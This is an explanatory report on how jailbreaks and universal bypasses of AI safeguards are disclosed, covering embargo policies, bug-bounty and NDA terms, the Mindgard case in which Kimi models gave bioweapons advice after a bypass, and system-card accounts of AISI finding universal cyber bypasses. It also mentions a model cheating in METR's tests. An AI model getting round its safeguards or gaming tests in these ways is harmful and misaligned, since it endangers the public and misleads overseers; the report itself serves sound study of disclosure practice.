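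Vendors will also finish their fixes at different times. Publishing when the first is ready would expose the rest, but waiting for the last would let one company keep the others' customers uninformed. A common deadline prevents any single vendor from blocking publication, provided the finder or coordinator can still withhold the method if a vendor misses the deadline.

### Fix and retest

In the bookseller's case, the developer might first add a filter that catches the reported technique and later retrain the model. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, allows for this sequence in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It accepts that a fix may be a filter, a change to the model's standing instructions or a change to how the system retrieves data. When a vendor asks for an extension, Mindgard considers the time needed for retraining, provided the vendor protects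 users with interim measures. But it may refuse to treat the case as closed if a small variation of the original request still gets through.

Somebody therefore has to test variations. A vendor that has seen all of the finder's examples can pass this test too easily, because it may have taught the assistant to refuse those exact requests and little else. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* lets the non-profit AI evaluator withhold some examples so that it can check later whether the vendor has fixed the broader problem. Our customer could send the developer 40 of her 50 working requests and keep 10 for the retest.

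Even after a clean retest, the bypass may still work some of the time. If 20 attempts after the fix all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Bringing that upper limit down to 1 per cent takes about 300 consecutive failures. Software testers rarely need this calculation, because a repaired line of code usually behaves the same way every time.

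The retest should include harmless requests, in case the fix blocks those too. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that testing is merely a performance unless organisations track the problems their testers find, rank them by risk, mitigate them and verify that the fixes do not introduce new problems.

The finder usually has little say over any of this. Gleave's organisation tests models for many leading developers before release, yet he and Barton-Cooper report that the companies dispute severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. Some government testers work more closely with the developers. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for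 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), help identify and repair weaknesses. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, notes that AISI had earlier described developers giving the testers deep access to their systems. An outside finder cannot expect that access, so a developer that wants to show that its fix works could ask such testers to confirm it.

### Publication and the length of the embargo

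CERT/CC publishes an advisory once the vendors' fixes are out, and users can compare the version number in it with their own. A notice about the bookseller's assistant can give a date and say that the developer has changed something, but customers can't inspect the change. The notice should therefore at least give the results of the retest and say who ran it.

The embargo also needs an end date in case no fix arrives. Under its August 2026 policy on AI flaws, Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish no later than 60 days afterwards, unless both agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to repair the flaw. This deadline applies to what Transluce calls security vulnerabilities, which include traditional software flaws and a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal bypasses and those that unlock serious help with cyberattacks or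 biological weapons.

To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also give malicious users real help towards near-term harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. A severe bypass with no feasible fix therefore seems to fall outside the definition and so outside the 60-day rule. Developers and testers disagree about how far bypasses can be fixed, and under this definition their dispute could also determine when the public learns of a bypass.

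Transluce handles other behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, deception or hate speech, case by case. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime. If an assistant flatters people who are making dangerous decisions, disclosing the flaw may help the public choose a safer product without giving criminals anything useful, so there may be no reason to delay disclosure.

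The policy has five exceptions:

- Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make weapons, especially if the flaw is in an open-weight model that nobody can feasibly patch.
- It may keep back some examples for retesting.
- It may give no advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour or have a pattern of retaliating against researchers.
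- It may be bound by a confidentiality agreement if a developer has given it privileged access.
- It may remove sensitive personal information.

The exception for confidentiality agreements could matter most, since the evaluators with the best access may be the least free to publish. Under such agreements, Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy. It wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Requirement 5.4 requires evaluators to publish and implement a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. If an evaluator with such a policy signs a strict confidentiality agreement with a developer, the policy may not fully apply to that developer's model.

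In November 2026, Anthropic announced much shorter disclosure periods for flaws it discovers in other people's software and reports to the vendors or volunteer maintainers. The policy does not cover bypasses of Claude that outsiders report to Anthropic. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut its window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for all others. If a maintainer doesn't respond, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. The window for flaws that attackers are already exploiting stays at seven days.

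| Policy | What it covers | Usual wait before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities in AI systems, including universal bypasses | At most 60 days, or longer by agreement |
| Mindgard | Vulnerabilities in other organisations' products, including AI | 90 days in one passage and 30 in another, with extensions |
| Anthropic, before 2027 | Flaws it finds in other people's software | 90 days |
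| Anthropic, from 2027 | Flaws it finds in other people's software | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 |
| OpenAI | Flaws it finds in other people's software | No fixed period; usually after the vendor consents |

Anthropic's reason is that independent rediscovery has become more common, so it can no longer expect a secret to last for months. The announcement gives no figures for this rise, but the benefit of a shorter embargo depends on how likely rediscovery is. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that somebody else finds a flaw, the chance that this happens is about 60 per cent within 90 days and 26 per cent within 30 days. If the daily chance is only 0.1 per cent, the figures are about 9 and 3 per cent, and a shorter embargo gains much less. In either case, a shorter embargo protects people only if the vendor repairs the flaw sooner or users take precautions.

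Anthropic says vendors cannot always fix some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure, in 30 or 45 days, and it will agree on a separate timetable for them. It also acknowledges a backlog of severe flaws that it reported more than 90 days earlier and has not yet disclosed, despite its existing deadline. It is giving those maintainers another 30 days. Deadlines put less pressure on vendors when the finder often extends them.

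OpenAI's policy avoids that problem by setting no strict timetable. It usually waits for the vendor's consent, but it may publish without it if, for example, the vendor is unreachable or has not acted diligently, or if attackers are exploiting the flaw. This lets OpenAI judge each case, but a vendor with no deadline can put off the repair. OpenAI also says it generally won't join other companies' bug bounties when it reports flaws, although a bounty is one of the main routes it offers people who find bypasses of its own models.

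The customer cannot simply copy any of these periods for its bypass. A developer can add a filter to a hosted assistant within days, which favours a short embargo, but retraining the model may take much longer. Anthropic's policy for software sets one deadline for disclosing a flaw and another for releasing full technical details, which will come 30 days after a patch is available. The customer could similarly announce the bypass's existence and severity after 30 days and withhold the method until the developer's fix had passed a retest.

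### When the vendor does not answer

A vendor may leave a report unanswered for weeks, as Mindgard says the Chinese developer Moonshot AI did. The main account is *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24.com article based on BBC reporting. In July 2026, Mindgard found it could bypass the safeguards of two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. It emailed the company on 27 July and again a week later. Mindgard says it heard from Moonshot only after the BBC asked the company for comment in September, at least five weeks after the first email. Mindgard published its findings on 12 September.

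Mindgard therefore waited 47 days, which is consistent with the 30-day deadline in its policy but only about half the 90 days the same policy gives elsewhere. The policy also lets Mindgard change the timetable at its discretion, so publishing early did not break the policy, but a vendor reading it could not have known which date to expect. Under Transluce's rule, the latest normal publication date would have been 25 September.

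Under the policy, Mindgard asks vendors to acknowledge a report within 7 days. If they don't, it should try to reach them at least three times, by several methods and over at least 30 days, and may then ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to help. The press account mentions only the two emails. If Mindgard follows the 30-day deadline, a coordinator would join just as publication was due, too late to do much. Under Anthropic's new 15-day limit, one would have joined on 11 August, a month before Mindgard published. A coordinator might have found someone at Moonshot who would answer, but could not have forced the company to fix anything.

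Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, was conducting an internal review and was talking with Mindgard. It told Mindgard by email that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. That may be true without contradicting Mindgard's report, because a model can refuse nearly all harmful requests made in ordinary ways and still fail repeatedly against one technique. A bypass report therefore needs to give the success rate of the technique itself. Ghosh notes in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that Mindgard's researchers did not establish whether the models' dangerous advice would work.

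Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights around the time of Mindgard's first email, which made repair harder. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July, the day of that email. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* confirms the release. An immediate reply would probably have come too late to stop it, but could have led Moonshot to warn businesses about to install the model. Neither press account mentions a fix. If Moonshot makes one, it will not reach copies already downloaded.

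## What vendors accept, pay for and keep confidential

A researcher who emails a vendor about a bypass can usually choose when to publish, as Mindgard did with Moonshot, but seldom gets paid. A bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws under stated rules, can pay tens of thousands of dollars but may require the researcher to keep the finding confidential indefinitely. Many vendors offer neither option because they publish no way to report any flaw.

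### How many vendors accept reports

Many companies advertise AI that they hardly use, so Piao and colleagues started from product lists in nine AI-related categories kept by the market research company Gartner. After merging the entries so that each company appeared once, they had 264 vendors. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy in the contact file that websites can publish for security researchers, on the main bounty platforms and through search engines, and then checked the vendor's own site.

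A study of 264 vendors found a policy, or at least a security contact, for 168 of them and nothing for the other 96 (36 per cent). About 40 per cent ran a bounty, and 16 per cent accepted reports without paying for them. Another 21 vendors gave only an address or a similar contact. Among companies that make their own models, only 8 per cent had no reporting channel.

Only 48 vendors, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant passages into 422 units and labelled each by theme. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 units, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of them then labelled the rest.

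They sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive** vendors (46, or 17 per cent) explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and offer guidance. Another 29 simply add AI to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI, direct AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- **Silent** vendors (115, or 44 per cent) have a policy or contact but do not mention AI in it.
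- **Restrictive** vendors (103, or 39 per cent) are the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright.

The last label is harsh on a start-up that has never thought about the matter. A vendor may also fix AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention, as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has done. The counts don't quite add up either, because 46 proactive vendors and seven that refuse AI reports make 53, five more than the 48 that supposedly mention AI.

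Piao and colleagues report that jailbreaking is in scope in 27 per cent of cases, but only 11 vendors mention it, of which three accept it and eight exclude it. The three that accept it are 6 per cent of the vendors that mention AI and about 1 per cent of all 264. If one more of the 11 accepted jailbreaks, the figure would rise from 27 to 36 per cent. Some vendors may also accept the same finding as "harmful or insecure output", which came up 22 times in the policies and which vendors accepted in 10 of those cases.

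The most common reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws of any kind were that the flaw had no demonstrable effect on security (eight vendors) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five said such flaws were hard to reproduce, four thought the risk was low, and two said they could not patch them.

Piao and colleagues looked at policies up to August 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their programmes since then. The researchers also could not see the terms of private bounties, and the programmes that pay for bypasses are private.

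### The largest developers' rules

**OpenAI** runs a public programme that excludes most bypasses and a private one that pays well for a few. OpenAI (2026) opened the public Safety Bug Bounty in March for AI risks that are not ordinary security flaws. It covers attacks in which an outsider's text takes over a user's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. An attack on an agent must work at least half the time, which excludes less reliable attacks that could still succeed against some users.

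OpenAI's bug bounty programme for abuse and safety risks excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. SecurityWeek reports that the programme follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with several additions. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

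OpenAI's private programme concerns biology. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal bypass that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its biological and chemical test questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered the same sum but used five questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme continuous and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI chooses the participants, and in both earlier rounds they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

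**Anthropic** has a similar private programme. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a test version of Anthropic's latest model. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal bypass of its classifiers, and grades the answers for detail and accuracy with an internal rubric. Participants may say that the programme exists and they belong to it, but may not disclose any bypass without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

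The published terms of Anthropic's and OpenAI's private bounties are narrower than Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest when they describe both as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic is mainly interested in biological threats, and OpenAI dropped chemistry from its description after the GPT-5 round. A researcher whose bypass unlocks only chemical or nuclear advice may therefore earn nothing from either company.

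Anthropic handles cyber bypasses of Claude Fable 5 much more openly. It opened an unpaid reporting channel for them on the bounty platform HackerOne after restoring access to the model, which it had withdrawn following US government intervention. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected vendors.

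Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't see cyber risks as less severe than biological ones, so they think Anthropic is more open about cyber bypasses because of outside pressure. The government's intervention gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled reports well. But biology may also call for more secrecy. Much of what a cyber bypass unlocks is useful to defenders, who can repair the software flaws it reveals, but there is no comparable way to fix people's vulnerability to a biological weapon once its recipe is published.

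Researchers can report other bypasses to Anthropic by email. Under the rules of its public security bounty, revised in May 2026, Anthropic pays no rewards for jailbreaks but invites researchers to submit them. The rules also require researchers to wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before disclosing a vulnerability, and they set no deadline for giving it. Anthropic promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other companies' services, and its responsible disclosure policy asks finders to notify each affected organisation separately. Participants in the biology programme do not have this freedom, although their findings may matter most to other vendors.

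**Google** excludes bypasses from its bounty but doesn't demand silence. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a separate bounty for AI flaws, which does not cover jailbreaks, prompt injection or alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds that an outstanding report can earn up to $30,000. A year earlier, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave the company's slogan on disclosure as "we buy bugs, not silence". Google asks for reasonable notice and time to fix the flaw before publication, but does not try to control what researchers disclose or how.

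Google and OpenAI also exclude bypasses that produce only information people can easily find elsewhere. A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excludes harmful answers that are already online, and OpenAI excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine. The bookseller's customer would earn nothing under either rule if the murderer's name were already on a fan site.

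**Meta** excludes jailbreaks too, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, though Piao and colleagues place it among the nine most encouraging vendors. Both can be right, because a vendor can welcome reports of data leaks from its AI products and still refuse reports of harmful answers. Meta also rejects AI issues that researchers cannot reproduce consistently, and it publishes a list of factors that reduce a payment.

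**xAI**, now SpaceXAI, pays between $250 and $20,000 for security flaws, according to the security notice on its website in February 2026. Researchers must send bypasses to a separate safety address, and the notice doesn't promise payment or a reply for these reports. It has no safe harbour and no terms on publication or on telling other vendors, and it limits most claims a researcher could bring against the company to $200. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises to take every safety report seriously, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply to a report sent to the safety address.

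| Programme | Accepts bypasses? | Top reward | May the researcher publish? | May the researcher tell other vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | No | $7,500 | Not specified in the announcement | Not specified in the announcement |
| OpenAI, private biology bounty | Universal ones | $50,000 | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic, private biology bounty | Universal ones | $35,000 | Only with consent | Only with consent |
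| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber channel | Yes | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty | No | $30,000 | Yes, after reasonable notice | Yes, after reasonable notice |
| xAI, security bounty | No | $20,000 | No terms in its security notice | No terms in its security notice |

Only two of the programmes that accept bypasses pay for them, and both require secrecy. The only programme that permits publication does not pay. Researchers who depend on bounties therefore have a strong reason to agree to secrecy.

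### Why vendors exclude bypasses or keep them secret

Google gave three reasons in 2024 for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounty. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who carries it out, so Google finds it hard to assess the effect on users. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so stopping them all might be impossible. In 2025 Google added that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and said it preferred to receive reports through its products' feedback tools.

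The first reason is weak for the most dangerous bypasses, because a weapon would harm people other than the chat assistant's user. OpenAI and Anthropic work around the second by setting fixed questions and paying for the first bypass that gets all of them answered, or for each new universal bypass. This makes claims easier to compare, but a bypass that unlocks something outside the questions may earn nothing.

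The third reason is partly about money. Testers have found numbers of universal bypasses in a range that includes 100, and paying Anthropic's top reward for that many in one model would cost $3.5 million. That is a good reason to limit payments, but Google could still accept detailed reports without paying. In 2024 Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to judge their effects and recognise duplicates.

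Google's difficulty in reproducing reports is a more persuasive reason. When its staff can't reproduce a reported answer, they don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong or the model gives that answer only once in a hundred attempts. Even so, about one in six of the more than 140 reports Google received in the first year led a product team to make a change, about the same rate as in its other bounty programmes. The programme excluded jailbreaks, so these figures don't show how useful jailbreak reports would be.

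Anthropic says it requires an NDA to protect the programme's confidentiality. Its list of secrets suggests more specific reasons. The test questions concern harmful biology, and developers and researchers could prepare for them if they became public. Participants may also see classifiers that Anthropic has not yet released. Above all, a published bypass could help criminals before the fix is ready.

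These are good reasons to keep the questions and the working method private, in some cases permanently. They don't explain why a researcher needs permission to say that a bypass existed and that Anthropic has fixed it.

### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to

In their August 2026 essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise vendors for requiring indefinite silence, grading reports privately and offering no safe route outside their programmes. Both work in safety research and draw on their own dealings with vendors, and Barton-Cooper has found universal bypasses for several model families. Researchers like them would benefit from more freedom to publish and better-paid ways to report, though Gleave has a reason not to offend the companies whose models FAR.AI tests. The NDA terms they quote match those on the companies' own pages. Their claims about how vendors treat reports rest more on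 personal experience, which other researchers may not share.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that people who find bypasses must either keep their work secret indefinitely or, as many do, post it on the social network X. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

Nondisclosure agreements may be keeping some researchers away. Hacker News users objected to the terms of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, and one wrote that the work suited their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments aren't enough to estimate how many skilled testers the agreements deter, and neither company needs every researcher to sign. But a bounty that loses even a few of the best researchers may miss the bypasses that are hardest to find.

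Secrecy could also lead researchers to take their findings elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a bypass on the black market. OpenAI's higher reward may make such sales less likely, but it will not satisfy a researcher who wants public credit.

The vendor decides whether a bypass succeeded and how serious it was, often using criteria that outsiders cannot see. A low grade saves the vendor money and lets it keep claiming that its model withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not document a case of a vendor deliberately grading a bypass too low, but researchers would struggle to prove one while both the criteria and the findings are secret.

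They want each vendor to publish its criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. If the vendor overruled that expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. These requirements would not force the vendor to publish the bypass. In biology, though, very detailed criteria could show attackers which information is most useful to them, so the vendor might have to show parts of the criteria only to vetted experts.

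A researcher whom the biology bounties reject, or who will not sign their agreements, can still report a weapons-related bypass to Anthropic, which invites such reports by email. But an emailed report earns nothing, and the researcher cannot be sure whether the legal protection in Anthropic's security policy covers the testing behind it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such a researcher has nowhere safe to report, which is too strong if it means that no address exists.

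They also want programmes to stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. OpenAI and Anthropic now meet the first request, since their biology bounties run continuously, but both still choose who may take part.

### Legal risks for vendors and researchers

Vendors may leave reports unanswered because they fear negligence suits. In such a suit, the plaintiff generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. If the company logged a report and graded it as severe, the plaintiff can easily prove that the company knew of the danger, and months without a fix help to prove carelessness.

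Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite SB 3444, a bill that would limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI, to show that AI companies worry about liability. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and retreated after public criticism, while Anthropic opposed it from the start. OpenAI's testimony shows that it wanted less exposure to lawsuits, but it is not evidence that OpenAI or any other company ignored a report for that reason.

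Ignoring reports is also a poor defence. The sender keeps a dated copy, and a court might judge a company more harshly for disregarding a warning than for trying and failing to fix the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic invite and pay for reports of some of the most dangerous bypasses, which creates records that a company afraid of lawsuits would avoid. Fear of liability is more likely to discourage a company with no programme, whose staff might be unsure whether to record an unsolicited email.

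Researchers face a more immediate risk because testing a safeguard usually requires asking for output that the vendor's usage policy prohibits. The vendor could close their accounts or, in principle, sue them for breaking its terms.

A safe harbour is meant to remove that fear, but only about a fifth of the 264 vendors Piao and colleagues studied offer one. Such a clause appears in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI and in 18 per cent of the others.

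A vendor's safe harbour may not cover bypasses. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. The policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, but on the same page Anthropic asks for reports of jailbreaks, so a researcher who reports one cannot be certain that the promise applies. Anthropic also does not promise to keep the researcher's account open. No vendor's promise can bind a public prosecutor or another company.

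OpenAI dealt with this more clearly in its bounty rules of July 2024, refusing to pay for reports about model behaviour but giving safe harbour to anyone who researched such issues in line with its policy. Other vendors could do the same, since protecting researchers from lawsuits doesn't commit a company to paying them. Google's policy on prohibited uses of its AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Google says this exception lets security researchers report vulnerabilities through its feedback buttons. This helps researchers worried about breaking the usage rules, but it is not a promise never to sue.

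Joining a private bounty removes much of the uncertainty about whether testing is allowed, because the vendor has authorised it. But if a participant finds a bypass that also works on another vendor's model, warning that vendor may breach the bounty's non-disclosure agreement.

### An agreement with an end date

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping NDAs but letting researchers give a high-level account of a bypass once it is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Researchers could also inform government bodies and any other vendor whose models the bypass affects.

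Suppose the bookseller's developer accepts the customer's report under an agreement like this, with a limit of 60 days. She can immediately warn the four other companies whose assistants have the same weakness. If the developer's fix passes its retest on day 40, she can announce that a universal bypass existed, that it unlocked endings, solutions and scores, and that the developer took 40 days to fix it. She must keep the exact requests and the spoilers secret. Under Anthropic's current biology terms, she would need permission to publish even the announcement.

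The case is harder if the bypass is still unfixed on day 60, because the developer could reasonably object that even a general description of the technique would help attackers. The agreement could therefore let the researcher publish only the bypass's existence, severity and fix status at that point, and describe the class of weakness after the fix.

The two sides may also disagree about what "high level" means. The developer could have a right to read the researcher's draft and ask her to remove dangerous details, but it would need to answer within a fixed period, such as two weeks, so that it couldn't block publication by never replying. An independent expert could settle disputes over particular details. Google's practice is an existing model for this kind of review. It regularly comments on drafts that researchers share with it and does not claim a right to stop them from publishing.

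## What vendors publish about their own safeguards

Testers who sign confidentiality agreements can rarely publish what they find, so customers depend heavily on what vendors choose to disclose. Much of this appears in system cards, developers' public reports on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. To judge how well the safeguards work, a customer needs to learn from the card whether anyone found a bypass, who found it, how much testing that took, how severe the bypass was and whether anyone retested the fix.

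### Two OpenAI system cards

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and GPT-5.6 (July 2026) answer several of these questions, partly because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models' safeguards.

OpenAI reported that AISI had found a universal bypass of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The bypass worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks the model carries out over many steps, and took AISI's experts six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem.

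The card then gives a more reassuring account of the work by other outside testers. OpenAI says that the launch version blocked "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns". This doesn't cover AISI's bypass, which came from separate work. OpenAI doesn't say how many bypasses the other testers found, or how many it excluded from that claim because they were unverified or less severe.

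OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal bypasses that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI tested the best bypass on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks using the bypass and 83.6 per cent without it, so the bypass hardly reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the bypass succeeded on 10.0 per cent of tasks, which fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

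Four private organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. AISI found universal cyber bypasses in every round of testing, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI says only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" these bypasses by launch, and that AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

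| Model and tester | Bypasses found | Testing effort | Severity | Retest of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, AISI | One universal bypass | Six hours | Worked on every cyber request supplied | AISI could not check the final version |
| GPT-5.5, other outside testers (cyber) | Number not given | Not given | Some were high | Launch version blocked the verified high-severity ones |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI's automated search | Universal ones, number not given | Over 700,000 chip-hours | Best one solved 10% of tasks | Success fell to 0% |
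| GPT-5.6, four private organisations | Number not given | More than a month | Not given | OpenAI says it mitigated all findings |
| GPT-5.6, AISI | Universal ones in every round | Often hours each | Allowed long cyber tasks | No retest result given |

OpenAI accepts that some universal bypasses probably exist for any model, and aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. AISI found one in a few hours, but it had help that attackers would not have. It could read the reasoning of the AI system that checks the model's answers, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and watch in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need longer, but the card doesn't show how much longer, because OpenAI reports no comparable test by skilled people with ordinary access.

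Where a result appears in a card also affects who notices it. OpenAI opens the GPT-5.6 card with the six things it considers most important to know, including the 700,000 hours of automated testing. A short passage near the end reports that AISI, an outside tester, repeatedly got past the safeguards. A customer who reads only the opening would miss this.

OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the card as a public summary of an internal report, and says the full report contains details that could help attackers. That justifies leaving out the working methods, but not leaving out how many bypasses AISI found, when OpenAI changed the safeguards, or how often attacks still succeeded.

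### Who decides what an outside tester can publish

AISI's result on GPT-5.5 appeared in OpenAI's card and in the press. The Decoder reported it under the heading "A universal jailbreak bypassed every safeguard", along with the problem that prevented AISI from checking the final version. AISI's bypass worked on every malicious cyber request it was given, but the heading overstates this result because the test did not cover biology, and OpenAI also reviews accounts over time and can ban them. Customers would have thought the safeguards weaker than AISI had shown if they saw only the heading, and stronger if they saw only OpenAI's sentence about the other testers.

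Outside testers do not always control their own reports. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. The approved post still reported that the model cheated unusually often in METR's tests, but readers cannot know whether OpenAI asked for anything to be removed. METR's disclosure at least lets them know that this could have happened, and every outside tester could include a similar one.

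### Comparing other developers

Customers choosing between developers need results they can compare. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes a Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Summer 2026 edition gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment, a grade that indicates "uneven validity or elicitation" and "little external input". Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

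The grades suggest that a SpaceXAI customer has less reason to trust the company's own assessment of its risks. But they cover risk assessment as a whole, so three companies with the same grade may disclose very different amounts about bypasses. Readers also cannot use a letter grade to answer any of the five questions about a particular bypass.

Independent tests can provide some of the missing figures, including for Google. The security company Gray Swan runs the same private tests on each new model and publishes the results. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 69 per cent against Google's model and 25 per cent against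 OpenAI's. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and vendors may close their accounts.

In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index, which tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests when users try common bypass techniques, and whether they still answer harmless ones. Measuring both prevents a model from scoring well by refusing nearly everything. But a model that resists common techniques may still fail against one that specialists spent six hours developing, so customers also need the results of expert testing.

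### Stating what a safeguard is for

Before customers can interpret any of these results, they need to know what the safeguard is meant to stop. When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5, it published a list of the cyber uses that the model's classifiers are and are not designed to block. The list has four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
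- **High-risk dual uses** include penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems. Anthropic expects to block these until it has better ways to limit them to trusted users.
- **Low-risk dual uses** include scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large share.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging and installing security updates, should get through, although the classifiers will sometimes block them by mistake.

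Anthropic knowingly accepts many of the mistaken blocks. It sets the classifiers to stop anything that does not look clearly safe, and calls the harmless or low-risk requests caught this way the "safety margin". It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic also lists activities that these classifiers do not cover, including fraud without malware, cheating in games and revealing Claude's standing instructions. Separate classifiers block some of these activities, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful.

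A bank that reads Anthropic's list of what its cyber classifiers are meant to block can learn that Fable 5 will probably refuse to help the bank's penetration testers. An online shop can learn not to rely on the classifiers to stop scams. The list also helps settle whether a finding counts as a bypass. Attackers learn little, because knowing that Anthropic wants to block ransomware doesn't show them how to get Fable 5 to write it.

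But the list describes what Anthropic intends, and gives no figures for how often the classifiers succeed. One limit also depends on other models, because Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. A request the classifiers should block this year may become acceptable next year if a competitor's model can then find the same flaws. Customers would need dated versions of the list to follow such changes.

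Microsoft publishes specific bypasses of App Control, a Windows feature that lets an organisation allow only approved programs to run. Its documentation names legitimate programs, some of them Microsoft's own, that attackers can use to get around the restriction. It advises administrators to block these programs unless they need them, and credits researchers who reported them. Publishing the names helps attackers somewhat, but it also lets administrators block the programs the same day. The case for naming bypasses is weaker for hosted AI models, because customers usually can't block a bypass themselves.

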